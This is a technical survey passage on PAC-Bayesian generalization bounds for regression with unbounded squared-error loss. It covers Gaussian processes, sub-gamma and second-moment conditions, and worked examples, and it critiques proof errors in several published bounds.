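Reeb and colleagues minimized the inverted Bernoulli bound with δ = 0.01, adjusting the hyperparameters and σ² by gradient descent. The hyperparameters belong to the prior, so choosing them from the data requires a union bound. After training, they rounded the logarithm of each hyperparameter to two decimals between −6 and 6. This leaves 1,201 possible values, so the union bound adds ln 1201 ≈ 7.09 per hyperparameter to the KL term. The noise variance affects only the posterior and needs no union bound. In a separate test with 2,000 artificial data points,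 rounding to one decimal barely changed the training and test errors.

Most of their experiments used a tolerance loss, which counts a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than ε. On the Boston housing data, with 506 points and 13 inputs, they trained on 80% of the points and repeated the split ten times. They had scaled the output to unit variance. The average results were as follows, where the ordinary method maximizes the marginal likelihood:

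| Tolerance ε | Bound, trained on the bound | Bound, ordinary method | Test error rate, trained on the bound | Test error rate, ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.536 | 0.501 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.432 | 0.115 | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.047 | 0.026 |

Training on the bound improved the guarantee but made the predictions somewhat worse. At ε = 0.6, the mean squared error on test data was 0.167, compared with 0.114 for the ordinary method. The fitted noise variance was 0.424 instead of 0.066, so the posterior followed the data less closely, much like the tempered posterior in the running example. The KL divergence contributes about 42 to the numerator of the penalty, the two hyperparameters contribute 14.2, and the confidence term contributes 8.3. Dividing the sum by the 404 training points gives a penalty of 0.160, which is large for an error rate near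 0.1.

Larger data sets gave much tighter bounds. For these, Reeb and colleagues used sparse Gaussian processes, which summarize the function by its values at 500 chosen inputs. They compared their method with two standard ones, of which Titsias's variational method did better. With ε = 0.6 the results were:

| Data set | Points | Bound, trained on the bound | Bound, variational method | Test squared error, trained on the bound | Test squared error, variational method |
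|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | 15,000 | 0.083 | 0.198 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| sarcos | 48,933 | 0.031 | about 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| kin40k | 40,000 | 0.115 | 0.212 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

The bounds fell by a factor of about two to three, while the squared errors roughly doubled. Reeb and colleagues suspected that the tolerance loss, which ignores the size of an error, had caused the increase, and they repeated the experiment with 1 − exp(−(error/ε)²), which resembles squared error for small deviations. Squared error on test data fell by 25% on pol, hardly changed on sarcos and rose by 12% on kin40k. They also proposed the capped squared error but reported no experiments with it. For an analyst who needs both accuracy and a guarantee, these results favour fitting several posteriors and comparing their bounds and test errors over minimizing the bound alone.

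Later work on Gaussian processes has mostly dropped the cap and made assumptions about the data instead. Föll and Steinwart (2019), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Deep Gaussian Processes*, study stacked Gaussian processes. They bound the exponential moments of an unbounded loss and assume that outputs are measured repeatedly at the same inputs. Flynn (2025), in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*, assumes noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and bounds the error of the predictions at the training inputs relative to the true function. This bound shrinks at the best possible rate as n grows, but it depends on the size of the unknown function, so it can't be computed from the data alone. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives risk bounds for linear models whose test inputs an adversary may have altered.

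*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* applies the capped procedure to simulated walking robots. The researchers trained a control program, froze it, ran it for 100 episodes and then fitted a neural network to predict the robot's future reward. To bound the squared error of these predictions, they divided it by a maximum B, inverted the Bernoulli bound and multiplied the result by B. For well-trained programs, when the researchers used recursive PAC-Bayes, the correlation between the bounds and the errors on another 100 episodes exceeded 0.9 in almost all of the five environments. On the humanoid robot, a six-stage recursion gave bounds about as tight as non-recursive bounds that used twice the data.

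### Errors that make a reported bound invalid

Most mistakes in these calculations make the bound too small. Simulations with a known risk detect only the worst of them, because a loose bound can stay above the risk even after an invalid step. Checking the calculation for the following errors is more reliable.

- **Wrong scale.** An analyst who forgets to multiply by B would report 0.1285 in the running example. This is below the training loss of 0.2506, which is impossible for a correct upper bound of this kind.
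- **A cap taken from the sample.** In 400 points with Gaussian noise, the largest squared error is typically about 2.4. Using that as B gives about 0.44, which the analyst might present as a bound on uncapped squared error. In the example with rare errors of 100, the true risk is 10.25. The warning sign is a value of B that matches the largest observed error, or a report that mentions no cap at all.
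- **A loss scaled by the sample.** A tolerance of 0.6 standard deviations is not fixed in advance if the standard deviation comes from the same data. The Boston housing experiment may have this flaw, although its effect is probably small.
- **A weight chosen afterwards.** Minimizing over β without paying for the list gives 0.460 instead of 0.514. The sign is an optimized β with no ln K in the penalty. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) points out the same restriction for its own free parameter. It notes that a grid and a union bound could remove the restriction, but instead derives a tighter bound directly, without optimizing the parameter.
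- **A prior tuned on the same data.** The KL divergence is then close to zero even though the posterior is narrow.
- **Unpaid selection among priors or caps.** Choosing the best of 100 raises the correct bound in the running example from 0.514 to 0.587. In large samples the cost can be negligible: Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations would barely affect their certificates, which used about 30,000 points. Trying many posteriors with one prior costs nothing.
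- **The wrong n.** If half of the sample went into the prior, only the other half counts in the denominator and in the training loss. Dividing by the full n halves the penalty.
- **Dependent data.** Copying every row of the running example would lower the calculated bound to 0.429 without adding any information. Repeated measurements of one person, or successive moments in one recording, have a milder version of the same effect. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* keeps only every third or fifth time step to weaken the correlation, but this does not make steps from the same episode independent.
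- **Untreated sampling error.** The report gives a Monte Carlo average for the training loss but no number of draws and no δ′.
- **Mismatched predictors.** The training loss belongs to the posterior mean, while the KL divergence belongs to the whole posterior. In the running example this changes the loss only from 0.2506 to 0.2500, but the difference can be large in a neural network. The guarantee for the posterior mean itself needs a separate argument.

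## Squared error without a cap, under Gaussian assumptions

Bounding squared error without a cap requires assumptions about the data. The natural choice is the model behind Bayesian linear regression, with Gaussian inputs and noise, because Ψ then has an exact formula. But with a Gaussian prior, this formula is finite only for small weights λ, however many training points there are, so the KL divergence continues to add a lot to the bound.

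### The theorem for unbounded losses

In *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015) proved the general inequality in the form that later work on regression uses. They describe it as a simple variant of a result in Catoni's 2007 monograph. The penalty is again [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/λ, but with Ψ replaced by an upper bound that depends only on λ and n. They call the existence of such a bound a Hoeffding assumption, because Hoeffding's inequality provides one when the loss is bounded. They also require the same bound with R and r exchanged, but need this only for a separate theorem comparing the Gibbs posterior with the best possible posterior.

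Ψ averages over predictors drawn from the prior, so the condition does not require every predictor to have a bounded loss. Alquier and colleagues note that it can hold for some unbounded losses if the prior has light enough tails, which make predictors with very large losses sufficiently improbable. They applied the theorem to classification, ranking and matrix completion, and left regression to others. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* takes the theorem as its starting point for unbounded losses.

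### Sub-gamma losses and a constant gap

Germain and colleagues applied the theorem to Bayesian linear regression. They draw a predictor f from the prior and one data point from the data distribution, and consider

V = R(f) − (loss of f at that point).

V has mean zero, and it is large when the point makes f look better than it is. The loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if

ln E[exp(tV)] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t.

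A Gaussian variable with variance s² satisfies this with equality. The loss is sub-gamma with variance factor s² and scale c if

ln E[exp(tV)] ≤ t²s²/[2(1 − ct)] for 0 < t < 1/c.

The second condition is weaker because it allows V to have exponential tails and requires nothing for t ≥ 1/c, where the expectation may be infinite.

For a sub-gamma loss with c < 1, Germain and colleagues set λ = n, the weight at which the Gibbs posterior for the log-likelihood is the Bayesian posterior. They obtain

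R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n + s²/[2(1 − c)].

The last term is a gap that does not shrink as n grows, like the constant (b − a)²/8 for bounded losses.

For linear regression they assume d independent inputs from N(0, σ_x²), a true coefficient vector w\*, and Gaussian noise with variance σ_e². The prior gives each coefficient the distribution N(0, τ²). For squared error, the constants are then

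c = 2σ_x²τ² and s² = 2[σ_x²(τ²d + ‖w\*‖²) + σ_e²(1 − c)],

where ‖w\*‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. If the inputs of the running example are standard Gaussian, c is 2, so the condition c < 1 fails and the bound does not apply.

Their own test used a much narrower prior, with variance 1/100. They simulated data with 20 standard Gaussian inputs, ‖w\*‖ = ½ and a noise variance of 1/9. The model's noise variance was 2, and the sample size ranged from 10 to 10⁶. The loss was the negative log-likelihood, which in this model is 1.266 plus a quarter of the squared error. These settings give s² ≈ 0.280 and c ≈ 0.005, and so a gap of 0.141. Since the best possible risk is 1.293, the bound tends to 1.434 as the sample size grows.

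The competing bounds require a bounded loss, so Germain and colleagues cropped the loss to between 1 and 4 for those bounds. They report that the sub-gamma bound gave tighter guarantees than both Catoni's bound with λ = n and the Hoeffding form with λ = √n, up to n = 10⁶. The Hoeffding form gave good guarantees only with about 100,000 points or more. Germain and colleagues concede that other parameters could have changed the comparison, because a larger s² loosens their bound and a wider cropping range loosens the others.

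### A step in the proof that fails

The comparison depends on a proof with an error in it. For a fixed coefficient vector w, let G(w) be the average of exp(λV/n) over one data point. The n points are independent once w is fixed, so

Ψ = ln(average over the prior of G(w)ⁿ).

The prior supplies one w, and all n points then test that same w. The printed proof instead writes Ψ as

n × ln(average over the prior of G(w)),

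which would be correct if each data point came with its own independent draw of w. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an nth power is at least the nth power of the average. The proof therefore computes something that is at most Ψ, when it needs something that is at least Ψ.

The difference can be large. Suppose two predictors each have prior probability ½, G is 1 for one and 1.1 for the other, and n = 100. The average of G¹⁰⁰ is 6,891, so Ψ is ln 6,891 ≈ 8.84, while the printed step gives 100 × ln 1.05 ≈ 4.88.

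In the experiment with 20 inputs, the correct expression becomes infinite. With λ = n, a calculation explained below gives

G(w)ⁿ = exp(nv/4)/(1 + v/2)^(n/2), where v = ‖w − w\*‖² + 1/9.

For a distant w, the numerator grows like exp(n‖w‖²/4), while the prior density falls like exp(−50‖w‖²). The denominator grows only like a power of ‖w‖, so it doesn't affect whether the average is finite. The average is finite when n/4 is below 50, that is, when n is below 200. At n = 200 the squares cancel, but a factor of exp(−100 w·w\*) remains, and it grows exponentially in the direction opposite to w\*. So Ψ is infinite for n ≥ 200, and the theorem gives no bound at λ = n. For smaller samples, the printed gap can be larger than necessary. At n = 100, the exact value of Ψ/n is about 0.02.

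An infinite Ψ shows only that this derivation of the inequality fails. The inequality itself is also false, because it is stated for every posterior and some posteriors violate it. With n = 10,000 and 20 inputs, there is almost always some direction in which the sample inputs have a mean square of only about 0.92 instead of 1. Suppose a posterior has the same width as the prior and is centred 10 units from w\* along that direction. Its risk exceeds its training error by about 100 × 0.08/4 = 2.0. Its KL divergence is about 5,000, so the printed bound on this difference is only 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64.

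No analyst would choose that posterior. For the Bayesian posterior, which stays near w\*, the values in the experiment probably lie above the true risk, but this is not guaranteed.

*PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) reports that the sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma results have "incorrect proofs" and offers one of its own theorems as a correction. The theorem assumes the loss is sub-Gaussian with the same s² for every parameter value, not just on average over the prior. Each G(w) is then at most exp(λ²s²/(2n²)), so multiplying over the points is legitimate and Ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n). This repairs the sub-Gaussian result but not the application to linear regression, because when the coefficients can take any value, the variance of the squared error grows without limit as w moves away from w\*, which violates the assumption.

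The version that Germain and colleagues deposited in the HAL archive in February 2017 predates this objection, and they do not appear to have published an erratum. *PACOH* (2020), which concerns learning a prior from several related tasks, states its sub-gamma condition in the same joint form, averaged over the prior and a single data point, so its step from one point to many needs the same check.

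### The exact term from the chi-squared distribution

Shalaeva and colleagues keep the same Gaussian assumptions but calculate Ψ exactly. For a fixed w, the prediction error is

y − w·x = (w\* − w)·x + noise.

This is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

v_w = σ_x²‖w − w\*‖² + σ_e².

Because the mean is zero, v_w is also the expected squared error, so R(w) = v_w.

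Dividing each of the n training errors by √v_w gives n independent standard Gaussian variables. The sum of their squares, n r(w)/v_w, has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For such a variable Q, the average of exp(tQ) is (1 − 2t)^(−n/2) whenever t < ½. Setting t = −λv_w/n shows that the average of exp(−λr(w)) over training samples is (1 + 2λv_w/n)^(−n/2). Multiplying by exp(λR(w)) and averaging over the prior gives

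Ψ = ln{average over w from π of exp(λv_w)/(1 + 2λv_w/n)^(n/2)}.

The paper misprints the chi-squared formula, but this result is correct. For a fixed w and a large n, the logarithm of the ratio is about λ²v_w²/n, so it tends to zero as n grows.

Germain and colleagues had discarded the denominator. Since the empirical risk is never negative, exp(λ(R − r)) is at most exp(λR), and they worked with this simpler expression. The simplification is valid but expensive. By Jensen's inequality,

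(1/λ) ln(average over π of exp(λR)) ≥ average over π of R,

so dropping the empirical term adds at least the prior-averaged risk to the bound. No amount of data reduces this, because n has disappeared from the expression. The same step explains the size of their gap. In their experiment, the squared-error part of the loss has a prior average of 0.140, and the gap is 0.141.

For the running example, suppose x is standard Gaussian, the true coefficient is 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.25. The prior-averaged risk is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. At λ = 0.4, dropping the empirical term gives an upper bound of 3.51 on Ψ/λ, while the exact formula with n = 400 gives a value of about 0.005.

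### Why a Gaussian prior limits λ

The exact formula still has to be finite. Under the prior N(0, τ²) for each coefficient, the density falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2τ²)), while exp(λv_w) grows like exp(λσ_x²‖w‖²). For any given n the denominator is only a power of v_w. The average can therefore be finite only if

λ < 1/(2σ_x²τ²),

apart from special cases in which equality is also allowed, such as a prior centred exactly at w\*. The sample size does not appear in the condition. A larger n raises the power in the denominator, but no power can offset an exponential.

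This limit puts a floor under the price of the KL divergence:

[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ > 2σ_x²τ² × [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)].

In the running example, σ_x² and τ² are both 1, so λ must stay below 0.5. For the Bayesian posterior, the KL divergence and the confidence term total 6.310, so they add more than 6.310/0.5 = 12.6 to a training error of 0.25.

More data make this worse, because the Bayesian posterior keeps narrowing. With 40,000 points and the same averages, the KL divergence would be 5.62 and would add more than 17.2 to the bound. In the experiment with 20 inputs, λ must be below 200, and at n = 10⁶ the Bayesian posterior's KL divergence adds more than 0.45 to the bound, compared with the reported gap of 0.141.

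A wider posterior lowers the bound, but the bound is still far above 0.5, the training error of predicting zero for every input. Just below λ = 0.5, the Gibbs posterior for the running example is close to N(0.25, 0.5). Its training error is 0.81 and its KL divergence is only 0.13. The bound is about 7.1, and 6.0 of that comes from the confidence term.

Narrowing the prior raises the limit on λ. With τ = 0.1, λ can approach 50, and although the KL divergence rises to 12.02, the charge falls to just over 0.30. But this improvement has a limit too. The KL divergence is at least ‖m‖²/(2τ²), where m is the posterior mean, so the charge always exceeds

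2σ_x²τ² × ‖m‖²/(2τ²) = σ_x²‖m‖².

The prior variance cancels. For a posterior centred at 0.5, the penalty term is more than 0.25 for every prior variance and sample size. The bound is therefore more than 0.5, so it cannot show that the fitted line predicts better than always predicting zero.

The argument measures ‖m‖ from the centre of the prior, so a prior centred near the right answer avoids the problem. In the earlier example of a split sample, the first half gave the prior N(0.4744, 1/801), and the KL divergence fell to 0.35. The limit on λ is now about 400. With λ = 120 and the other 200 points, the exact formula gives Ψ = 3.82, and the penalty is

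(0.35 + 3.00 + 3.82)/120 = 0.060.

The full posterior has an average error of 0.2507 on the second half, which gives a bound of 0.310 on uncapped squared error. This is well below the bound of 0.514 for the error capped at 4.

The value 3.82 assumes a true coefficient of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25. An analyst who knew both could calculate the risk of every line without a bound. Because Ψ increases with v_w, upper limits can replace the exact values, but they must come from outside the sample. If the analyst knew the true coefficient but could assume only that the noise variance is at most 0.5, Ψ would be 13.1 and the bound would be 0.388.

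### When the term converges

Shalaeva and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit on Ψ. The inequality (1 + a/b)^b > exp(ab/(a + b)), which holds for positive a and b, leads to

Ψ ≤ ln(average over π of exp(2λ²v_w²/n)).

They used this expression to argue that if λ grows slowly enough with n, the whole bound converges to the risk. Guo and colleagues found that the argument fails for a Gaussian prior. Because v_w² contains ‖w‖⁴, its exponential grows faster than any Gaussian density decays, so the simplified limit is infinite for every positive λ and every n. The argument also fails with the exact formula. In the running example, λ = n^(1/3) is already too large at n = 1.

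Guo and colleagues supply a condition under which Ψ does converge. For a fixed λ, Ψ tends to zero as n grows if

average over π of exp(λσ_x²‖w − w\*‖²) is finite.

The proof takes the limit inside the average over the prior. For each w, the ratio in the exact formula tends to 1 as n grows and never exceeds its numerator, exp(λv_w). If the numerator has a finite average over the prior, the dominated convergence theorem justifies this step. The average of the ratios then also tends to 1, so its logarithm tends to 0.

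They prove this for regressions with several outputs, whose noise may be correlated, and for inputs with any mean and covariance. For a Gaussian prior, their condition becomes λ < 1/(2ν₁τ²), where ν₁ is the largest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], the matrix of mean products of the inputs. The paper also includes the endpoint λ = 1/(2ν₁τ²), but the average is infinite there. A prior restricted to a bounded set satisfies the condition for every λ. Wang and Yang similarly assume bounded predictors for squared error.

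With λ fixed, the bound tends to the averaged training error plus [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ, so it need not converge to the risk even when Ψ converges. In the running example at λ = 0.49, Ψ is down to 0.003 with 400 points, and almost all of the looseness comes from the KL and ln(1/δ) terms.

### Dependent data

Only the calculation of Ψ, not the change of measure or Markov's inequality, uses the independence of the training points. Shalaeva and colleagues therefore extend their result to Gaussian inputs that depend on one another, as in a time series. They replace v_w in the denominator of the exact formula with the smaller quantity q_n‖w − w\*‖² + σ_e², where q_n is the smallest eigenvalue of the joint covariance matrix of all n inputs. As n grows, q_n cannot increase (the paper describes it as increasing but uses the fact that it decreases).

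The resulting bound on Ψ generally does not vanish. Suppose the inputs in the running example have variance 1 and their correlation halves with each time step. Then q_n falls towards 1/3, and at λ = 0.4 the bound on Ψ/λ stays near 1.3 however long the series is.

The paper's main application is to ARX models, which predict the next value of a series from its own past values and those of an external input. The derivation has another gap here, because it treats the noise as uncorrelated with all the inputs, while in such a series the noise in one value becomes part of the next input. If the series is pure noise e_t and the predictor multiplies the last value by w, the error is e_t − we_{t−1}. Consecutive errors are then correlated, but the formula treats them as independent, so it gives too small a value for Ψ. The result still holds when the noise is independent of the whole input series.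 *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) treats a broader class of dynamical systems with sub-Gaussian noise, including under squared error. Its bound again contains logarithms of exponentials averaged over the prior, in addition to the KL divergence and the confidence term.

### A calculation for recommender systems

Guo and colleagues computed a bound of this kind for linear autoencoders on large data sets. These models recommend films or songs by multiplying a list of the items a user has chosen by a square matrix W. They trained W on 70% of the users. For each remaining user, they hid about half of the chosen items and measured how well W predicted the hidden items from the rest. The loss is the squared error summed over all items, and the MovieLens data set has 26,744 items.

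The prior was Gaussian, centred at the trained matrix, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each entry. Such a narrow prior permits a large λ. The researchers tried ten values, the powers of 2 up to 512, with δ = 0.01 and a union bound, and 512 always gave the smallest bound. For a given prior and λ, they derived a closed formula for the best Gaussian posterior, so they did not need an iterative search. With the weakest regularization they tried, the results were:

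| Data set | Risk | Empirical risk on test users | Limit on Ψ/λ | KL and confidence terms | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M | 61.66 | 66.99 | 61.66 | 0.01 | 128.66 |
| Netflix | 87.22 | 90.87 | 87.23 | 0.01 | 178.11 |
| Million Song Dataset | 15.96 | 16.58 | 16.01 | 0.01 | 32.60 |

Guo and colleagues call the bound tight because it is always less than three times the risk, but their method makes a factor of about two almost unavoidable. The data consist of zeros and ones, so the chi-squared formula does not apply, and they dropped the empirical term instead. Dropping it adds at least the prior-averaged risk to the bound. Since the prior is concentrated on the trained matrix, its averaged risk is nearly the same as the posterior's. The bound is therefore close to the empirical risk plus the true risk, and the KL divergence hardly affects it.

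They also compared seven versions of the model with different amounts of regularization. Versions with smaller bounds generally ranked the hidden items better. On MovieLens, the bound fell from 128.66 to 118.91 while NDCG@100, a standard measure of ranking quality, rose from 0.434 to 0.451. On the Million Song Dataset, however, the smallest bound and the best ranking came from different versions. The risk shows much the same pattern as the bound, which is expected because the bound includes it.

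The calculation needs population moments for the same reason. To average exp(λR(W)) over the prior, one must know R(W) as a function of W. For squared error, this function depends on the mean products of the inputs and outputs in the population. Guo and colleagues compute these by treating the complete data set as the population and counting how often each pair of items occurs together. These mean products determine the risk of any matrix, and Guo and colleagues used them to compute the risks in the table. They acknowledge that most applications have no such complete data set, because new data keep arriving.

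Their population also includes the users on whom they trained the model, which probably explains why the risk on MovieLens (61.66) is lower than the error on the test users (66.99). Including them also conflicts with the requirement that the prior be independent of the sample, because the test users are exactly those not in the training set.

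## Conditions that can replace the cap

The exact formula for Gaussian data requires the whole distribution of the errors. Because squared error is never negative, an upper limit on its second moment, a much weaker assumption, is enough to bound it without a cap. The second moment here is the average fourth power of the prediction error.

### The second moment of a single predictor

An upper bound on the risk R fails only when the empirical risk r is too low. A few very large errors in the sample raise r, which loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The bound can fail when the sample happens to contain no such errors, but even then r is at least zero, so R − r is at most R.

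To limit the exponential moment, start with e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, which holds for u ≥ 0. Write ℓ for the loss of a fixed predictor at one data point, set u = tℓ for some t > 0, and average over the data:

E[exp(−tℓ)] ≤ 1 − tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2 ≤ exp(−tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2).

The last step uses 1 + a ≤ e^a. Multiplying by exp(tR), setting t = λ/n and taking the product over the n independent points gives

average of exp(λ(R − r)) ≤ exp(λ²E[ℓ²]/(2n)).

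Hoeffding's inequality has the same form, with C²/8 in place of E[ℓ²]/2. The argument doesn't limit how far r can rise above R, but such a limit isn't necessary for an upper bound on the risk.

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, prove a similar lemma that replaces E[ℓ²]/2 with the larger of the variance and the squared mean. E[ℓ²] is the sum of the variance and the squared mean, so E[ℓ²]/2 is the average of the two and never exceeds the larger one.

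### Averaging over the prior

Suppose that M is an upper limit on the second moment of every predictor the prior allows. Then Ψ ≤ λ²M/(2n), and the general inequality becomes

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λM/(2n).

No such M exists for the prior N(0,1) in the running example, because the second moment grows like w⁴. We therefore restrict the prior to |w| ≤ 1, and again take x to be standard Gaussian, the true coefficient to be 0.5 and the noise variance to be 0.25. The error of line w is then Gaussian with variance v = 0.25 + (w − 0.5)², so the average fourth power of the error is 3v². This is largest at w = −1, where v = 2.5, so M = 18.75.

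The restriction raises the prior density inside the range and lowers the KL divergence from 3.31 to 2.93. (The posterior must stay inside the range too, but the part cut off is 20 standard deviations from its mean.) The KL and confidence terms add up to 5.93, and the best weight is about 16. The penalty is

5.93/16 + 16 × 18.75/800 = 0.371 + 0.375 = 0.75,

and the bound on uncapped squared error is 1.00.

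This is about twice the bound of 0.514 for the error capped at 4, but it is smaller than the bounds that known limits on the data would give. *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) still assumes such limits on the inputs and outputs, and also limits the coefficients, for linear regression with squared error. If |x| and |y| were at most 3, squared error would be at most (3 + 3)² = 36 for |w| ≤ 1. The Hoeffding form with the best fixed weight would then give 3.35, and Catoni's bound with β = 1.5 would give 1.16.

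The value of M has to come from outside the sample, because data can show that an assumed M is too low but can't confirm that it is high enough. In the earlier example where one point in a thousand has an extra error of plus or minus 100, M is about 100,000 and the bound is about 55, above the true risk of 10.25. But most samples contain none of those points, and an M estimated from their average fourth power would be thousands of times too small.

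Most of the penalty comes from lines that fit badly. E[ℓ²] reaches its maximum of 18.75 at w = −1, a slope that the data rule out. Averaging exp(λ²E[ℓ²]/(2n)) over the prior, instead of using its maximum, lowers the limit on Ψ from 6.0 to 2.6 and the bound to 0.79.

A larger improvement comes from subtracting the second moment before the change of measure. Write m(f) for the second moment of predictor f and take

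h(f) = λ(R(f) − r(f)) − λ²m(f)/(2n).

For every f, the average of exp(h(f)) over training samples is at most 1, so its average over any prior is too, including the unrestricted N(0,1). The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λm(ρ)/(2n),

where m(ρ) is the second moment averaged over the posterior. The analyst now needs a limit only for predictors that the posterior actually uses. Suppose it is safe to assume that every line with a slope between 0.3 and 0.7 has a second moment of at most 1, about four times the largest value under the Gaussian model. With λ = 71 and the original prior, the bound is 0.43.

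### A separate range for each predictor

Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes unleashed*, replace the single maximum of a bounded loss with a maximum K(f) for each predictor, which they call the hypothesis-dependent range condition, or HYPE. They use the theory of self-bounding functions to show that the average of exp(λ(R − r)) is at most exp(λ²K(f)²/(2n)). The second-moment argument gives the same result in one step, because ℓ² ≤ K(f)². *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* applies Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor separately, which tightens the bound by replacing the 2 in the denominator with an 8.

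For linear regression, Haddouche and colleagues assume that ‖x‖ ≤ B and |y| ≤ C. They use absolute error, not squared error, so that K(w) = B‖w‖ + C. With the prior N(0, τ²) for each coefficient, the average of exp(λ²K(w)²/(2n)) is finite only if

τ² < n/(λ²B²).

The largest permitted λ therefore grows like √n, whereas for squared error with Gaussian data it does not grow. The argument fails for squared error because the maximum would be (B‖w‖ + C)², whose square grows like ‖w‖⁴, so the average would be infinite for every Gaussian prior.

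If |x| and |y| never exceeded 3 in the running example, λ would have to stay below 20/3 ≈ 6.7. The KL and confidence terms would then add more than 0.94 to an average absolute error of about 0.40. With Hoeffding's constant, λ could approach 13.3 and these terms would add just over 0.47. In the theorem for N coefficients, Ψ adds a further term proportional to N.

Haddouche and colleagues computed the bound on simulated data with 10 and 50 coefficients, but the results are hard to interpret. As printed, the target is the square root of an inner product that is negative for about half of the inputs. They also reported the smallest bound over as many as 17 values of the exponent that sets λ without mentioning a union bound, which would have added ln 17 = 2.8 to the KL divergence.

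The condition suits problems where B and C are known from physical facts, such as the range of a measuring instrument, and do not have to be estimated from the sample.

### Cumulant generating functions

A more general condition covers bounded, sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma losses at once. The cumulant generating function of a predictor's shortfall is ln E[exp(t(R − ℓ))], considered as a function of t. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, assume a known convex function ψ(t) that is at least as large for every predictor. For a fixed t = λ/n, a slight extension of a 2021 theorem by Banerjee and Montúfar then gives

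R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (1/t) × {[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n + ψ(t)}.

For a loss between 0 and C, ψ(t) = C²t²/8. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call a finite second moment a weaker assumption, noting that distributions such as the Pareto can have a finite variance but no cumulant generating function. For a non-negative loss, however, the condition involves only the exponential of −ℓ, so a second moment of at most M for every predictor gives ψ(t) = Mt²/2. Knowing more about the distribution gives a smaller ψ. If the analyst knows that the errors in the running example are Gaussian, ψ(t) = v²t² is valid for each line, and the bound with the restricted prior falls from 1.00 to 0.86.

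Their main contribution is a way to avoid fixing t. They divide the possible values of the KL divergence into the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to n. Within an interval the divergence is known to within 1, so the best t no longer depends on the data. A union bound over the n intervals then adds ln n + 1 to the KL divergence. The method doesn't need a formula for the best t, which a well-designed grid of weights does. A second version uses infinitely many intervals with decreasing shares of δ, and its cost depends on the KL divergence instead of n. With M = 18.75 and the restricted prior, the options compare as follows:

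| How the analyst handles the weight | Added to KL + ln(1/δ) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 16, fixed in advance | 0 | 1.00 |
| List of 20 weights, one close to the best | 3.00 | 1.17 |
| Infinitely many KL intervals | 4.24 | 1.23 |
| n KL intervals | 6.99 | 1.35 |

These conditions all use the same ψ for every predictor. Ioar Casado and co-authors showed in 2024 that ψ can differ between predictors and enter the bound as an average over the posterior. If ψ_f is the function for predictor f and M_f is the maximum over t of t(R − r) − ψ_f(t), the probability that M_f exceeds x is at most e^(−nx) for a positive shortfall. The mean of e^((n − 1)M_f) is therefore at most n, and the usual change of measure adds ln n to the KL divergence. With the unrestricted prior N(0,1) and ψ_w(t) = v²t², the bound in the running example is 0.34. Here v is the unknown risk of line w, so in practice an upper limit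 has to replace it.

Zhang and colleagues tested two bounds of this type, one for sub-Gaussian losses and one based on a cumulant generating function, while training a neural network to classify CIFAR-10 images. The bounds were 5.17 and 5.08 and hardly fell during training. The untrained network had a test loss of 2.30, the same as guessing among the ten classes.

### Estimating the second moment

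In 2019, Ilja Kuzborskij and Csaba Szepesvári published a bound that contains both m(ρ) and its empirical counterpart, the average squared loss on the training points. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a similar bound with no weight to choose. If both second moments equal 0.188, their approximate value under the Gaussian model, this version gives 0.52 for the running example with the prior N(0,1). It is looser than the bound with a well-chosen fixed weight, mainly because its logarithmic term is 24.6, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ) alone.

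The empirical part can be computed, but m(ρ) depends on new data. Zhang and colleagues object that this makes such bounds hard to use, because the posterior depends on the training sample, so that sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate of m(ρ). Held-out data would remove this bias, but rare, very large errors would still be a problem.

Their alternative is to estimate a constant under the prior, which doesn't depend on the sample. The constant K must satisfy

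average of exp(γ(R(f) − ℓ)) ≤ exp(γ²K)

for every γ in a chosen range, where the average is over f from the prior and one data point. They estimate K by drawing predictors from the prior and using the training data, and then use the penalty [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(γn) + γK. Limiting γ to a range away from zero and letting K depend on the width of the prior gave much smaller constants than the two other bounds.

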